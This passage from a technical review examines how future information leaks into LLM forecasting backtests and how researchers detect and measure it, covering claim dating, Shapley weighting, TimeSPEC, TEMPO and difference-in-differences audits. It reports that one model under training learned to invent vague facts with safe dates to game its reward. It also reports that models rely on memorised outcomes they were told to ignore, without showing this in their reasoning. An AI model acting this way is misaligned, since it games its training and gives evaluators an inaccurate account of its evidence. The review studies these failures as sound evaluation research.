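When a model makes a forecast, it receives the ten most recent events announced before the forecast window. Liu and colleagues checked the dates of 50 events by hand. The agents had dated 47 correctly and one a day early. The other two were one or two days late, which is harmless. With a sample of 50, the true share of early dates could be as high as about 11%.

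An event dated before a forecast can still leak later information if the agents chose it with hindsight. The hypothesizer is given the numbers for the whole period, and its searches extend to the end of that period instead of stopping at the start of each forecast. The cotton price, for example, had one of its peaks on 19 February. Suppose a forecast starts on 17 February and the benchmark supplies an event announced on 16 February. The announcement was public before the forecast started, but the agent may have looked for it only because the price peaked three days later. If the price had stayed flat, the model might have received a different event or none. The pipeline therefore fails Fonseca's test, under which changing only the later data must not change the forecast.

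Even identifying a peak just before the forecast window reveals something about the future, because a high point counts as a peak only once the series has fallen.

The descriptions can leak as well. An event keeps the date of its announcement, but the enricher may add details from pages published up to a week later. Forecasts of the daily series cover 12 days, so a description could include information from more than half of the forecast window. In one case, the agents started from an 18 February article about a study of drug costs and moved the event to 14 February, when the study came out. That date is right for the study, but any detail taken from the article was not public until four days later.

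Liu and colleagues call Google's date limit a "strong guarantee" that the dates are valid, which is hard to reconcile with the audit by El Lahib and colleagues. The verifier is instructed to use a page's original date and ignore any later "updated" date, so a page with later additions could pass as old.

Leaks in the event text probably made little difference to the average score. TimesX measures error relative to a simple forecast that repeats the last seasonal cycle, which scores 1. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.670 with a description of the series and a calendar. Adding the events left its error almost unchanged at 0.674. The events helped only in combination with statistics on related series, where they lowered the error from 0.674 to 0.650. Leaks therefore lowered this model's error by at most a few per cent, unless misleading events hid part of their effect. They may matter more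 for currencies and metals, where language models did best compared with number-only models, a result Liu and colleagues attribute to the events.

The researchers also replaced the text in Time-MMD with events from their own pipeline, and Gemini's error fell from 0.906 to 0.840. They attribute the drop to better text. That may be right, but selecting events with hindsight would also lower the error.

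### Errors before and after June 2024

Liu and colleagues also compared forecasts from before and after June 2024, the training cutoff of Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They used the 120 series of search interest and kept the instructions the same. TimesFM-2.5 and Moirai-2.0, which read only numbers and whose training data excluded these series, show whether the later period was harder to forecast:

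| Model | Error before June 2024 | Error after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.514 | 0.594 | +0.080 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.606 | 0.681 | +0.075 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.563 | 0.573 | +0.010 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 0.691 | 0.696 | +0.005 |

After the cutoff, the language models' errors rose by about 16% and 12%, while the other two's rose by less than 2%. Gemini was more accurate than TimesFM before the cutoff but less accurate after it, so a benchmark that used only the earlier period would have wrongly ranked Gemini higher.

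This is good evidence of memorised outcomes, but it doesn't measure leaks in the text, because the same agents collected the events for both periods in retrospect. If they let in later information at the same rate in both periods, both columns are too low and the difference between them stays about the same. The comparison could also mislead if the news happened to be less informative after June 2024, since that wouldn't affect models that read only numbers.

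### What happens when the text is replaced

A leak in the text can raise a model's score only if the model makes use of what the text says. Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics or Structure?*, tested this for three systems that had reported gains from the text in Time-MMD: Aurora, TaTS and MM-TSFlib. They replaced the text in five ways and left the numbers alone. One replacement listed the true future values, in sentences such as "The target will be 12.4", both in training and in the test. The table shows the change in mean squared error compared with the original text:

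| Replacement | Aurora | MM-TSFlib | TaTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text | +0.02% | +0.05% | 0.00% |
| The same neutral sentence everywhere | +0.03% | +0.16% | 0.00% |
| Text from other dates, same subject | 0.00% | −0.01% | 0.00% |
| Text on a different subject | −0.01% | −0.03% | 0.00% |
| The true future values | +0.02% | −0.14% | 0.00% |
| Text component switched off | 0.00% | +1.87% | +7.54% |

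The systems forecast equally well with irrelevant text, and even being told the answer didn't help them. Yet switching off the text component made two of them worse. Sridhar and colleagues traced this to a column of numbers that comes with the text, a rough forecast that a language model derived from earlier values of the series. TaTS computes its forecast as

forecast = 0.5 × f(numbers, text) + 0.5 × p,

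where f is the forecasting model and p is this column. The switch removes the text and p together, so earlier comparisons had credited the text with the contribution of p. In MM-TSFlib, setting p to zero while keeping the text raised the error by 1.52%, which accounts for most of the 1.87%. The researchers found no detectable contribution from the text itself.

The column may contain a separate leak that inspecting the text would not reveal. In the formula, p comes from the rows the system has to forecast, and each row's value is based on the history before that row. If that history includes rows inside the forecast window, the value for the fifth step depends on the first four outcomes.

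One subject, US disaster grants, dominates the averages in the table. In *TiMi*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report errors for 11 models on the same benchmark. The errors for disaster grants are between 71 and 100, while those for every other subject are at most 1.4, so an effect limited to flu or gasoline would hardly show in the average. But Sridhar and colleagues also give results by subject, and apart from isolated exceptions these show the same lack of response.

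Leaked text can't explain much of the reported gain for these three systems, but the text in Time-MMD may still contain leaks. The systems turn text into numbers with BERT and GPT-2, older language models that represent numerals poorly. Sridhar and colleagues suggest that a sentence such as "a sharp rise is expected" would be a better test. A model that reads well could benefit from a leak that these systems missed, and Gemini's error changed when it received different text for the same series.

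If replacing the text makes forecasts worse, the model was using the text, but it may have used legitimate information or a leak. Xu and colleagues found that replacing the text with random strings or empty text worsened forecasts on Fidel-TS, and concluded that models use the meaning of the text. The result would be the same if the original text leaked observed weather from the forecast window. Shuffling the dates doesn't separate the two cases either, because it removes the legitimate information along with the leak.

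Tests that replace the language model instead of the text are similarly ambiguous. TiMi, the system of Lin and colleagues, has a language model infer future developments from the text in Time-MMD. Removing the component that uses the text raised the error by up to 12% on some subjects but did not raise it for traffic. Using a language model with random parameters also made the forecasts worse, which Lin and colleagues take as evidence that knowledge from pre-training guides the forecast. That knowledge could include the outcomes, because the series end in May 2024 and the language model, Qwen2.5-7B, came out that September.

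## Checking whether the stated reasons rest on later facts

If a model writes a rationale, an evaluator can look for later facts in the reasons it gives.

Later facts are easy to miss because they tend to make a rationale more convincing. Zhang and colleagues, who defined a leaked claim by the date it became available, asked the model Qwen3.5-35B to predict Kevin Durant's yearly pay under his next contract, using only information from before 23 June 2019. The model cited reports from "late June" that Durant had agreed to $164 million over four years with the Brooklyn Nets, and predicted $41.0 million a year. The true figure was $41.06 million, but news of the deal came out on 30 June. Another answer, with no leaked claims, was based on the league's salary rules and predicted $29.5 million. A reader who compared the two without checking dates would prefer the first, because it names a team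 and a sum and is almost exactly right.

### A judge that sees only the series

Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *TSQueryBench*, tested language models as judges of explanations of time series. The judge receives a series T, a question q and an explanation e, and returns a grade

y = f(T, q, e),

which is 0 for incorrect, 1 for partly correct and 2 for fully correct. The judge follows five criteria:

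- The explanation describes the patterns in the series correctly.
- Its numbers are right.
- It answers the question.
- Its reasoning is coherent.
- It makes no claims without a basis in the data.

For example, if a series jumps from 16.17 to 89.20 at step 35, a correct explanation identifies that step and gives the increase as about 451.5%. The best of six models picked the correct explanation from three options 84% of the time, but fewer than 40% of the explanations it wrote itself were fully correct.

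All 500 series are synthetic and have no causes in the outside world, so the benchmark's criteria did not need to cover when evidence became public. The same criteria would fail on real share prices. Suppose two explanations both attribute Tuesday's fall to weak sales, but one model got this information from Monday's company report and the other from Wednesday's newspaper. The judge would give both the same grade, because its inputs include neither the reference date nor the source. The last criterion can't separate them either, since a strict reading rejects any cause outside the series and a loose reading accepts both explanations.

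A model judge may prefer the leaked version. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) cites studies in which model judges favoured an authoritative tone and fluent style, regardless of correctness. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges preferred answers labelled as written in 2025 to those labelled 1950. Neither paper tested leaked rationales, but an explanation copied from the next day's news would probably benefit at least from the bias towards authoritative, fluent writing.

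### The leaked share of a rationale

Zhang and colleagues check dates directly. They require the model to list single facts, each with the date it became public, then write a paragraph of reasoning that may use only those facts, and then give a forecast. They check the claims in the list.

The next step is to date each claim. 30 to 50% of claims need no search, because definitions and stable background facts automatically pass and statements of the outcome or its consequences automatically fail. For the others, a small language model judges whether the stated date is plausible. If it isn't, the system searches the web and a language model extracts the earliest reliable date from the results.

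A leaked claim may have decided the forecast or made no difference to it. To estimate its influence, the system reruns the forecasting model with different subsets of the claims and calculates a Shapley value for each claim. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. For claim i out of n,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

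where the sum runs over all subsets S that lack claim i, and v(S) is the forecast when the model sees only the claims in S. The result is the average change that the claim makes to the forecast over all orders in which the claims could be added. Finally,

leaked share = Σ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|,

where ℓᵢ is 1 if claim i leaks and 0 if it doesn't.

Take the invented country again. On 20 February, a model has to forecast whether the central bank will raise its interest rate on 25 March. It makes three claims:

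- A: Inflation in January was 3.1%, above the bank's target (public on 12 February).
- B: The bank's governor warned in January that rates might have to rise.
- C: The bank told lenders to prepare for a rise (public on 18 March).

Without any claims, the model gives a rise a probability of 40%. With A alone it gives 50%, with B 45% and with C 80%. With A and B it gives 60%, with A and C 85%, with B and C 80%, and with all three 90%. The table shows how many percentage points each claim adds in each possible order:

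| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 5 | 35 |
| B, A, C | 15 | 5 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 5 | 35 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 10 | 5 | 35 |

The three values add up to 50 points, the difference between 40% and 90%. Only claim C leaks, so the leaked share is 35/50 = 70%, even though C is one of three claims.

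Weighting can also lower the figure. On the question about sanctions against Elon Musk, four of the seven claims (57%) leaked, but they accounted for 46% of the influence. The most influential claim was that Musk had to pay a $20 million fine, which answered the question.

A set of n claims has 2ⁿ subsets, so 8 claims require 256 forecasts and 20 would require more than a million. The system runs a forecast on every subset when there are up to 8 claims and otherwise estimates the values from at most 1,200 subsets.

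The leaked share is a proportion, so it doesn't show how much the claims changed the forecast. If every change in the table were a tenth as large, C would add 3.5 points instead of 35, but the leaked share would still be 70%.

### Results on 2,769 questions

Zhang and colleagues applied the measure to three models. Of their questions, 1,942 came from Autocast and had settled before every model's training cutoff, so the models could have memorised the outcomes. The other 827 came from ForecastBench and settled after every training cutoff. The models answered once with only an instruction to ignore later information, and once with documents from a date-filtered search as well. The table gives the average leaked share:

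| Questions and method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older questions, instruction only | 5.2% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Older questions, date-filtered search | 13.1% | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| Newer questions, instruction only | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Newer questions, date-filtered search | 16.7% | 17.0% | 18.5% |

Search raised the share of leaked claims for every model. The models could not have memorised the outcomes of the newer questions, so nearly all the leaked claims there must have come from misdated or later-edited pages that passed the date filter. The 0.2 to 0.6% that remains without search comes from claims the models made up, which happened to carry late dates.

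Search leaked more on the newer questions, whereas El Lahib and colleagues found more later information in pages for older ones. The subjects may explain part of this difference, because ForecastBench includes questions about share prices and economic series, and publishers constantly update pages on these. A model that has not learned an outcome in training may also rely more on its documents.

### Contaminated reasoning and inflated accuracy

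For Claude Sonnet 4, search raised the leaked share in the rationales for the older questions from 1.0% to 4.7%, but accuracy (one minus the Brier score) rose only from 83.9% to 84.2%. The leaked facts may have repeated information the model had already memorized, or legitimate evidence may already have supported the same answer.

Three smaller tests with Qwen3.5-35B show that the leaked share and accuracy can come apart in either direction. All the performance measures run from 0 to 1, and a random ranking of shares would score 0.5 on average:

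| Task | Leaked share, instruction only | Leaked share, with search | Performance, instruction only | Performance, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court rulings | 11.7% | 32.5% | 0.815 | 0.835 |
| Basketball salaries | 58.5% | 61.7% | 0.635 | 0.889 |
| Ranking five shares by return | 26.0% | 73.3% | 0.704 | 0.724 |

With search, the leaked share nearly tripled on the stock rankings, but performance barely changed. On salaries, performance jumped even though the leaked share hardly moved. The salary rationales already relied heavily on later contracts before the model could search, and the search probably supplied the exact sums that the model had remembered only roughly. The leaked share doesn't reflect that improvement because it counts an inaccurate memory of a contract the same as a correct copy.

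Evaluators need the leaked share to judge whether a model can justify its forecasts from evidence available at the time. To measure how far a backtest overstates forecasting skill, they need the change in accuracy that the leaks cause. Scores alone don't provide that change, because an ordinary backtest can't separate leakage from skill or from a model's better knowledge of recent times, as *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) proves.

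One case in *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows how hard it is to attribute a good score to a leak. A model with search was asked to rank five energy companies by their returns over the six months from December 2019. Its ranking was perfect, but five of its 12 claims leaked information, some of it from as late as 2025. Zhang and Stadie conclude that the model in effect looked up the answer, but none of the leaked claims they quote gives a share price or a return. The model put Chevron first because of production forecasts, one of them from 2018, and Occidental last because the documents didn't mention it. Leaked figures affected the places in between. A random order of five companies has a 1 in 120 chance of being right, so one perfect ranking among 100 questions could also be luck.

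### Rebuilding an answer from checked claims

Zhang and colleagues also use their claim checker to correct answers as the model produces them. The system, TimeSPEC, works in five steps:

1. The model searches with a date filter and drafts a rationale and a forecast.
2. A supervisor, also a language model, splits the draft into claims and dates them, searching the web where a date is doubtful.
3. If any claims leak, the model searches again with different queries and writes a new draft without them.
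4. The supervisor checks the new draft.
5. The model makes a final forecast from the question and the claims that passed, with an instruction to add no other facts.

On the older questions, TimeSPEC reduced the leaked share to 1.8% for Qwen3.5-35B, 1.0% for Kimi-K2.5 and 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4. Accuracy was 0.3 to 1.5 points lower than with unchecked search. On the newer questions, the leaked share fell to between 2.7% and 4.2%.

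These results roughly show how much of the benefit of search was legitimate. Search raised Qwen's accuracy on the older questions from 80.5% to 85.4%, and with TimeSPEC it was 83.9%. If TimeSPEC's loop removed all the leaks and nothing else, leaks accounted for 1.5 of the 4.9 points gained.

The loop can also remove legitimate evidence. Zhang and colleagues call TimeSPEC's low estimate of Durant's salary an honest error, caused by not knowing the contract. But one of the claims that passed as clean in the first rationale put the league's maximum salary for a player of his experience at about $39.9 million. A forecaster who expected one of the best players in the league to get the maximum would have been within 3% of his actual salary. TimeSPEC's estimate of $29.5 million therefore reflects the evidence it lost or misread more than the limits of what anyone could have known on 23 June.

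The low leaked shares also partly reflect how Zhang and colleagues measured them. The supervisor and the final evaluation use the same instructions for dating claims and the same search service. If both give a leaked claim the same wrong date, the supervisor keeps it and the evaluation counts it as clean.

### Training a model to choose older evidence

TEMPO, the method in the second Zhang and Stadie paper, changes the model itself. The model has to learn to choose its evidence by the reference date. A fixed list of forbidden facts would not work, because a fact from 2021 is a leak in a backtest set in 2020 but legitimate evidence in one set in 2022.

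During training, the model writes 12 answers to each question, and a checker counts the leaked claims in each. If even one of the 12 answers contains a leak, the accuracy of the forecasts is ignored for the whole group. An answer with k leaked claims then receives a reward of

exp(−0.5k),

plus a small bonus for well-supported clean answers. No leaks earn 1, one leak earns 0.61 and three earn 0.22. Only if all 12 answers are clean does the reward depend on the forecast:

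reward = performance × share of evidence cited × (number of facts / 8) × (words of reasoning / 120).

The last two factors can't exceed 1, and the share of evidence cited counts as at least 0.2. Training then makes the better answers in each group more likely. If each answer has a 10% chance of containing a leak, all 12 in a group are clean only 0.9¹² ≈ 28% of the time, so a model that still leaks has little chance to gain from better forecasts. For Qwen3.5-35B on salaries, no groups were clean at the start of training and 81.2% were clean at the end.

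The reward includes factors for evidence and reasoning because earlier versions failed. Under the first version, the share of evidence cited fell from 88% to 53% within 50 training steps, as the model learned to make up vague facts with safe dates. Under the third, the model wrote fewer facts and shorter reasoning as training went on.

Zhang and Stadie tested the method on two models and on events outside the training set. For salaries, they trained on American football, baseball and ice hockey and tested on basketball. The table gives Qwen3-30B first and Qwen3.5-35B second. Leaked claims are a simple percentage here, without weighting by influence:

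| Task and method | Leaked claims | Performance | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares: instruction only | 5.4% / 12.7% | 0.584 / 0.690 | 94.6% / 88.4% |
| Shares: date-filtered search | 9.8% / 6.8% | 0.578 / 0.603 | 83.2% / 90.5% |
| Shares: TimeSPEC | 1.7% / 1.5% | 0.517 / 0.590 | 73.8% / 75.5% |
| Shares: TEMPO | 2.5% / 2.4% | 0.625 / 0.630 | 99.3% / 95.7% |
| Salaries: instruction only | 8.1% / 11.9% | 0.607 / 0.558 | 83.0% / 80.0% |
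| Salaries: date-filtered search | 18.2% / 3.7% | 0.751 / 0.778 | 76.0% / 84.9% |
| Salaries: TimeSPEC | 2.6% / 0.7% | 0.638 / 0.656 | 71.2% / 75.0% |
| Salaries: TEMPO | 3.7% / 1.7% | 0.658 / 0.631 | 91.2% / 92.0% |
| Court rulings: instruction only | 2.2% / 2.1% | 0.757 / 0.675 | 61.7% / 69.0% |
| Court rulings: date-filtered search | 3.2% / 4.0% | 0.875 / 0.890 | 85.8% / 81.4% |
| Court rulings: TimeSPEC | 0.1% / 0.8% | 0.824 / 0.811 | 65.2% / 73.0% |
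| Court rulings: TEMPO | 0.7% / 0.6% | 0.804 / 0.741 | 75.7% / 74.1% |

TimeSPEC had fewer leaked claims than TEMPO in five of the six comparisons, and each method forecast better in three. TEMPO's reasoning cites more of the evidence. TEMPO also uses fewer resources, because it answers in one step without searching, whereas TimeSPEC typically makes about ten searches per question to check claims. The high share of cited evidence only weakly suggests that the model relied on that evidence, because the training directly rewarded citations.

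### Testing the answer instead of the reasons

Another approach is to look for the later fact in the answer. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, a benchmark presented at the EACL conference on computational linguistics, first check that a model has memorised a fact. They then ask about it from a date before it became public, without giving the model any documents. The benchmark has four tasks:

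| Task | Number of items | What counts as a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a share price a year ahead | 1,757 | A prediction within 3% of the true price |
| Give the date of an unforeseeable event | 304 | The correct date |
| State facts about a Wikipedia topic | 630 | A fact found in the latest version of the page but not in the old one |
| List notable research papers | 98 | A paper first published on or after the reference date |

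When the prompt only set the scene at an earlier date, GPT-4o's share price predictions showed leakage in 86.6% of cases. An explicit instruction not to use later information cut this to 7.2%, but the average gap between the model's predictions and those of human analysts rose from $72 to $491. The model avoided the true price by giving numbers no sensible forecaster would have given, so a low leakage rate doesn't guarantee a realistic forecast.

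Leakage was higher when the reference date was close to the event. GPT-4o gave the correct date for 67.3% of events when the reference date was a week earlier, 34.0% when it was a month earlier and 12.1% when it was a year earlier. Liu and colleagues think models have trouble distinguishing events before a nearby date from events after it. Guessing may also contribute, because a model that picks a day at random from the next seven will be right one time in seven if the event falls in that week. On research papers, no form of instruction brought any model's leakage below 38%.

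Liu and colleagues report that more accurate answers tend to leak more. GPT-4o's results on share prices fit this pattern, but the averages for the Wikipedia task don't, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked the most and was the least accurate.

These models are old, but Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, found that newer ones still leak on the same kind of question. The instruction "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" worked better than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and both worked better before the question than after it. They also trained two small models to criticise answers by explaining which facts came after a given reference date. This cut leakage in the models' own answers by 41.9 and 37.8 percentage points on average, although the training never showed them a correct answer to imitate.

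### Facts a model uses but does not state

A claim checker can only examine what the model writes down. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowledge the model leaves out still affects its forecasts. Nine models answered about 470 forecasting questions with an instruction to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Some questions had settled before all the models' training cutoffs and others after. If the instruction worked, the models should have done equally well on both groups, but it closed only 48% of the performance gap between them.

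This hardly ever showed in the models' reasoning. When they reasoned step by step under the instruction, more than 98% of their reasoning on the older questions contained no reference to later events. That share was slightly higher for models trained specifically to reason than for the others (98.8% against 98.2%), but their gap in Brier score between the two groups of questions was larger (0.097 against 0.067).

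To check whether the newer questions were just harder, Li and colleagues used questions about the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's training cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better), although the two performed about equally well on questions whose outcomes neither could have memorised. DeepSeek was evidently using knowledge it had been instructed to ignore.

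This casts doubt on what the clean answers from TimeSPEC and TEMPO show. When asked to rank five healthcare companies by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020, TimeSPEC put the vaccine maker Moderna first with no leaked claims, citing its stock market recovery in 2019. That is a possible reason, but a model that had learned about the pandemic in training would have made the same choice and could have given the same reason. TimeSPEC's last step tells the model to use only the checked claims, but this instruction doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

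TEMPO's share rankings raise a similar doubt. Models trained with TEMPO scored 0.625 and 0.630 on rankings for the pandemic period. Without that training, the same models scored 0.476 and 0.497, no better than chance, on rankings from early 2026, after their training cutoffs. Zhang and Stadie take the difference as proof of genuine prediction from older evidence, but unstated memory of the outcomes would also produce it. Testing the trained models on the 2026 rankings would help to decide between the two explanations.

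Shapley values don't solve the problem, because removing claims doesn't remove what the model memorized in training. Suppose the model in the interest-rate example memorized that the bank raised its rate. It might give a probability of 88% with no claims and 90% with all three. The Shapley values then add up to 2 percentage points, and the leaked share is a fraction of only those 2 points, although memorization produced most of the forecast.

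A model can also read a leaked page and cite only older ones. The evaluator can still inspect every document the model received, but can't do the same for what the model memorized in training.

### Errors in dating the claims

The checker searches the same web that the later information came from. If a page shows an old date but contains a later addition, the checker may date the addition too early and miss the leak. If the first report of a fact has disappeared from the web, the checker may date the fact too late. Zhang and colleagues reduce the risk by comparing several sources. Their test on newer questions, which models answered without search, shows that the checker rarely raises false alarms when models have no later information, but it doesn't measure how many leaks the checker misses.

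The TEMPO paper contains what looks like a missed leak. A model with search had to predict whether Carol Luther would win her appeal for disability benefits, with a reference date of 4 June 2018. One of its claims was that the appeals court had reversed the denial, which was the outcome it had to predict. The checker accepted a date of 1 April 2018 for this claim and counted it as free of leakage. Even the correct date might not have exposed the leak, because according to the paper, the reference date is the day the result became public and only later dates count as leaks. Despite having the answer in its evidence, the model predicted only a 65% chance that Luther would win.

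Checking dates also doesn't establish whether a claim is true. In the energy example, the model without search gave closing prices for all five companies on 29 May 2020. These prices imply that Halliburton gained the most and Chevron the least, but Chevron came first in the true ranking, so the model must have invented at least some of them. Zhang and Stadie treat them as the actual prices. An invented price with a late date adds as much to the leak count as a remembered one, although only the remembered one could help the forecast.

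The checker passes invented facts if they have early dates. In the energy example, it passed one rationale in which Occidental's revenue fell by 14% in the third quarter of 2019 and another in which it rose by 10%. In a salary example, it flagged the statement that the basketball player Patty Mills was 33, because he turned 33 nine days after the reference date. Anyone who knew his date of birth could have worked that out in advance, so it isn't a leak by Zhang and colleagues' definition.

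The choice of checker and weighting can change the results dramatically. Both papers tested Qwen3.5-35B on 137 basketball salaries, 100 share rankings and 100 court rulings:

| Task and method | Leaked share in the first paper | Leaked claims in the TEMPO paper |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries, instruction only | 58.5% | 11.9% |
| Salaries, date-filtered search | 61.7% | 3.7% |
| Shares, date-filtered search | 73.3% | 6.8% |
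| Court rulings, date-filtered search | 32.5% | 4.0% |

Weighting by influence explains only part of the difference. In the first paper, an unweighted count of the five most influential claims still gives 52.0% for salaries with search and 72.8% for shares. The searches also differed, and some reference dates may have too. The first paper's checker looked up doubtful dates on the web. The TEMPO paper used a language model to judge whether each date was plausible, and counted claims without a date as clean. Leakage figures from the two papers are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and task.

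## Telling leaked documents apart from memory, recency and skill

A model's score may depend on retrieved or memorized information that its rationale doesn't mention. Evaluators therefore also look for leaks by running the same backtest under conditions that differ in one respect and comparing the scores.

In an invented example, a model answers questions about events from before and after its training cutoff, using three different sets of documents. The figures are Brier scores (lower is better):

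| Events | No documents | Clean documents | Live search with a date filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training cutoff | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| After the training cutoff | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

The model can't have memorised the later events, so the second row shows the effect of the documents. Clean documents improved the score by 0.03. Live search improved it by another 0.06, probably because of leaks if the two sets of documents were otherwise similar. An evaluator who only switched live search on and off would have seen a gain of 0.09 and couldn't have told how much of it came from leaks.

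Without documents (the first column), the model did better on the older events by 0.07. This could be because it had memorised the outcomes, because the older questions were easier, or because it knew the period better.

### Changing the timing, the news or the names

A trading rule that uses no language model can show how much a leak adds to returns when memory plays no part. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested such a rule on news from 2026. The rule bought a share for a day after a headline about good results or a raised outlook, and sold it short after a bad one. It earned 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched to prices by calendar date and trades ran from close to close. It lost 0.07% per trade when headlines were matched by publication time and trades started at the next open. The difference came mainly from 178 headlines published after the close,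 on which the average result fell from a gain of 1.03% to a loss of 0.08%. The two tests differed in trading price as well as matching, so the difference combines the effects of both errors.

Wang also removed the headlines from two models' prompts or replaced them with headlines about another company. The trading agents earned as much as before, so their returns did not come from the news.

Hiding a company's name makes it harder for a model to recall memorised outcomes, but also harder to use legitimate knowledge about the company. In the study of earnings announcements, Wang separated these two effects by comparing named and anonymous runs before and after the training cutoff. Before the cutoff, an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash earned 0.33% per announcement with names shown and 0.01% with names hidden. After the cutoff, the named version lost 0.26% and did worse than the anonymous one,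 which is good evidence that its earlier advantage came from memory.

When agents chose which shares to buy after bad news, seeing company names helped at least as much after the cutoff as before it. The names may have helped there because the model had background knowledge about the kind of company whose shares had fallen.

### Recency can look like memory

The usual check for memorised outcomes compares a model's scores before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tried this kind of comparison on models that should pass it. For each of five models, they took ForecastBench questions that settled at least 30 days after the training cutoff, split them at the median settlement date and compared the earlier half with the later. Their score was

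(crowd's forecast − outcome)² − (model's forecast − outcome)²,

which is positive when the model beats the crowd.

None of the outcomes should have been in the training data, yet GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.5 did significantly better on the earlier questions, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor using the check would have flagged all four for leakage. Only MiniMax-M3 passed, with a gap of 0.017.

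Zhang and Stadie attribute the gaps to recency. A model trained on text up to November has information about which bills are pending and which candidates lead the polls. This information helps more with questions that settle in January than in July. It is legitimate, but it produces better scores near the training cutoff, just as memorised outcomes do.

MiniMax-M3 had the latest training cutoff, so its questions covered the shortest period. When the researchers restricted all five models to that period, March to July 2026, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017 and none was significant. The size of the gap seems to depend on the length of the period the questions cover. These estimates are not very precise, since the confidence intervals still extend to about 0.05.

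The result can't support every model's stated training cutoff, although the researchers also use it that way. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so it can't have memorised anything from March 2026. If its training data ran a few months past the stated cutoff of September 2024, leakage would affect only its older questions, which the shared period excludes.

### Why scores alone cannot measure the inflation

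Let m be a model's average squared error on events before its training cutoff. Let m₀ be the error it would have had with legitimate knowledge only, and L the improvement due to memorised outcomes. Then

m = m₀ − L.

A backtest measures only the error m. If m is 0.10, the model's error without leakage may also be 0.10, or it may be 0.25, with leakage lowering it by 0.15. The forecasts and outcomes would be identical in both cases.

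Zhang and Stadie prove that, from scores alone, L can be anything from 0 to 1 − m, which is 0 to 0.90 in this example. Asking more questions would give a more precise estimate of m, here 0.10, but wouldn't narrow that range. The upper end is unrealistic, because anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% every time. If we assume that the model would have done at least that well without leakage, L is between 0 and 0.15, so it's still possible that there was no leakage.

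Scores after the training cutoff measure the honest error on later events, but they don't determine it for earlier ones, because the theorem allows honest performance to vary with time in any way. For the same reason, equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a backtest is free of leakage. If the earlier questions were harder, a model with an error of 0.15 in both periods could have had an honest error of 0.20 on the earlier ones.

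### Using a known training cutoff or a clean model

To measure the inflation, an evaluator needs outside information about m₀. Zhang and Stadie describe two ways to get it.

One method compares a model's average error on events just before and just after the exact date of its training cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while memorised outcomes should stop at the cutoff. If the average error is 0.14 just before that date and 0.19 just after it, the jump of 0.05 measures the leakage at the cutoff. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity. It doesn't measure leakage for events years before the cutoff unless the evaluator also assumes how performance without leakage changed over that time.

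The jump can be too small for two reasons. The web contains few accounts of events from the last weeks before a cutoff, so the model had little chance to memorise them. And some events that settle just after the cutoff, such as an election with a clear favourite, were practically decided before it.

The other method uses a second model that can't have memorised any of the outcomes because its training data ends before the test period. Suppose the audited model's error rises from 0.10 on events before its cutoff to 0.18 on later ones, while the clean model's error rises from 0.17 to 0.20 on the same two groups. The clean model's rise of 0.03 reflects recency and difficulty. The estimated inflation is therefore

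(0.18 − 0.10) − (0.20 − 0.17) = 0.05,

and the audited model's corrected error on the earlier events is 0.15. This is a difference-in-differences. The two models don't have to be equally good, but their honest performance has to change by the same amount.

A model too weak to benefit from recent knowledge makes a poor control. In an audit of Qwen3.5-35B, using the old GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control gave an apparent inflation of 0.055. With GPT-5 as the control, the researchers found no significant inflation for Qwen or for four other models. Qwen's scores could still be inflated, because its developer gives only a year for its training cutoff. The model may have memorised events on both sides of the boundary that the researchers chose, and equal inflation on both sides would cancel out.

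### Half a leak gives three quarters of the gain

A leak need not reveal the whole answer to improve a score considerably. Let h be the model's honest forecast, o the outcome and w the fraction of the distance between them that the leak moves the forecast. The new forecast is

f = (1 − w)h + wo.

Subtracting o from both sides gives f − o = (1 − w)(h − o). The leak therefore multiplies the squared error by (1 − w)². If the honest squared error is b = (h − o)², the improvement is

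b − (1 − w)²b = b × w(2 − w).

For an honest forecast of 0.4 and an outcome of 1, b is 0.36:

| Fraction of the leak absorbed (w) | Forecast | Squared error | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.176 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

Squaring penalises large errors most, so moving a forecast halfway to the actual outcome removes three quarters of its squared error. A safeguard that halves how far a complete leak shifts the forecast therefore removes only a quarter of the inflation.

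Zhang and Stadie derived the rule for memorised outcomes, but the same arithmetic applies to outcomes leaked by documents. In the experiment by El Lahib and colleagues, strongly leaking pages cut the Brier score from 0.242 to 0.108. Moving every forecast a third of the way to the outcome would have produced the same reduction.

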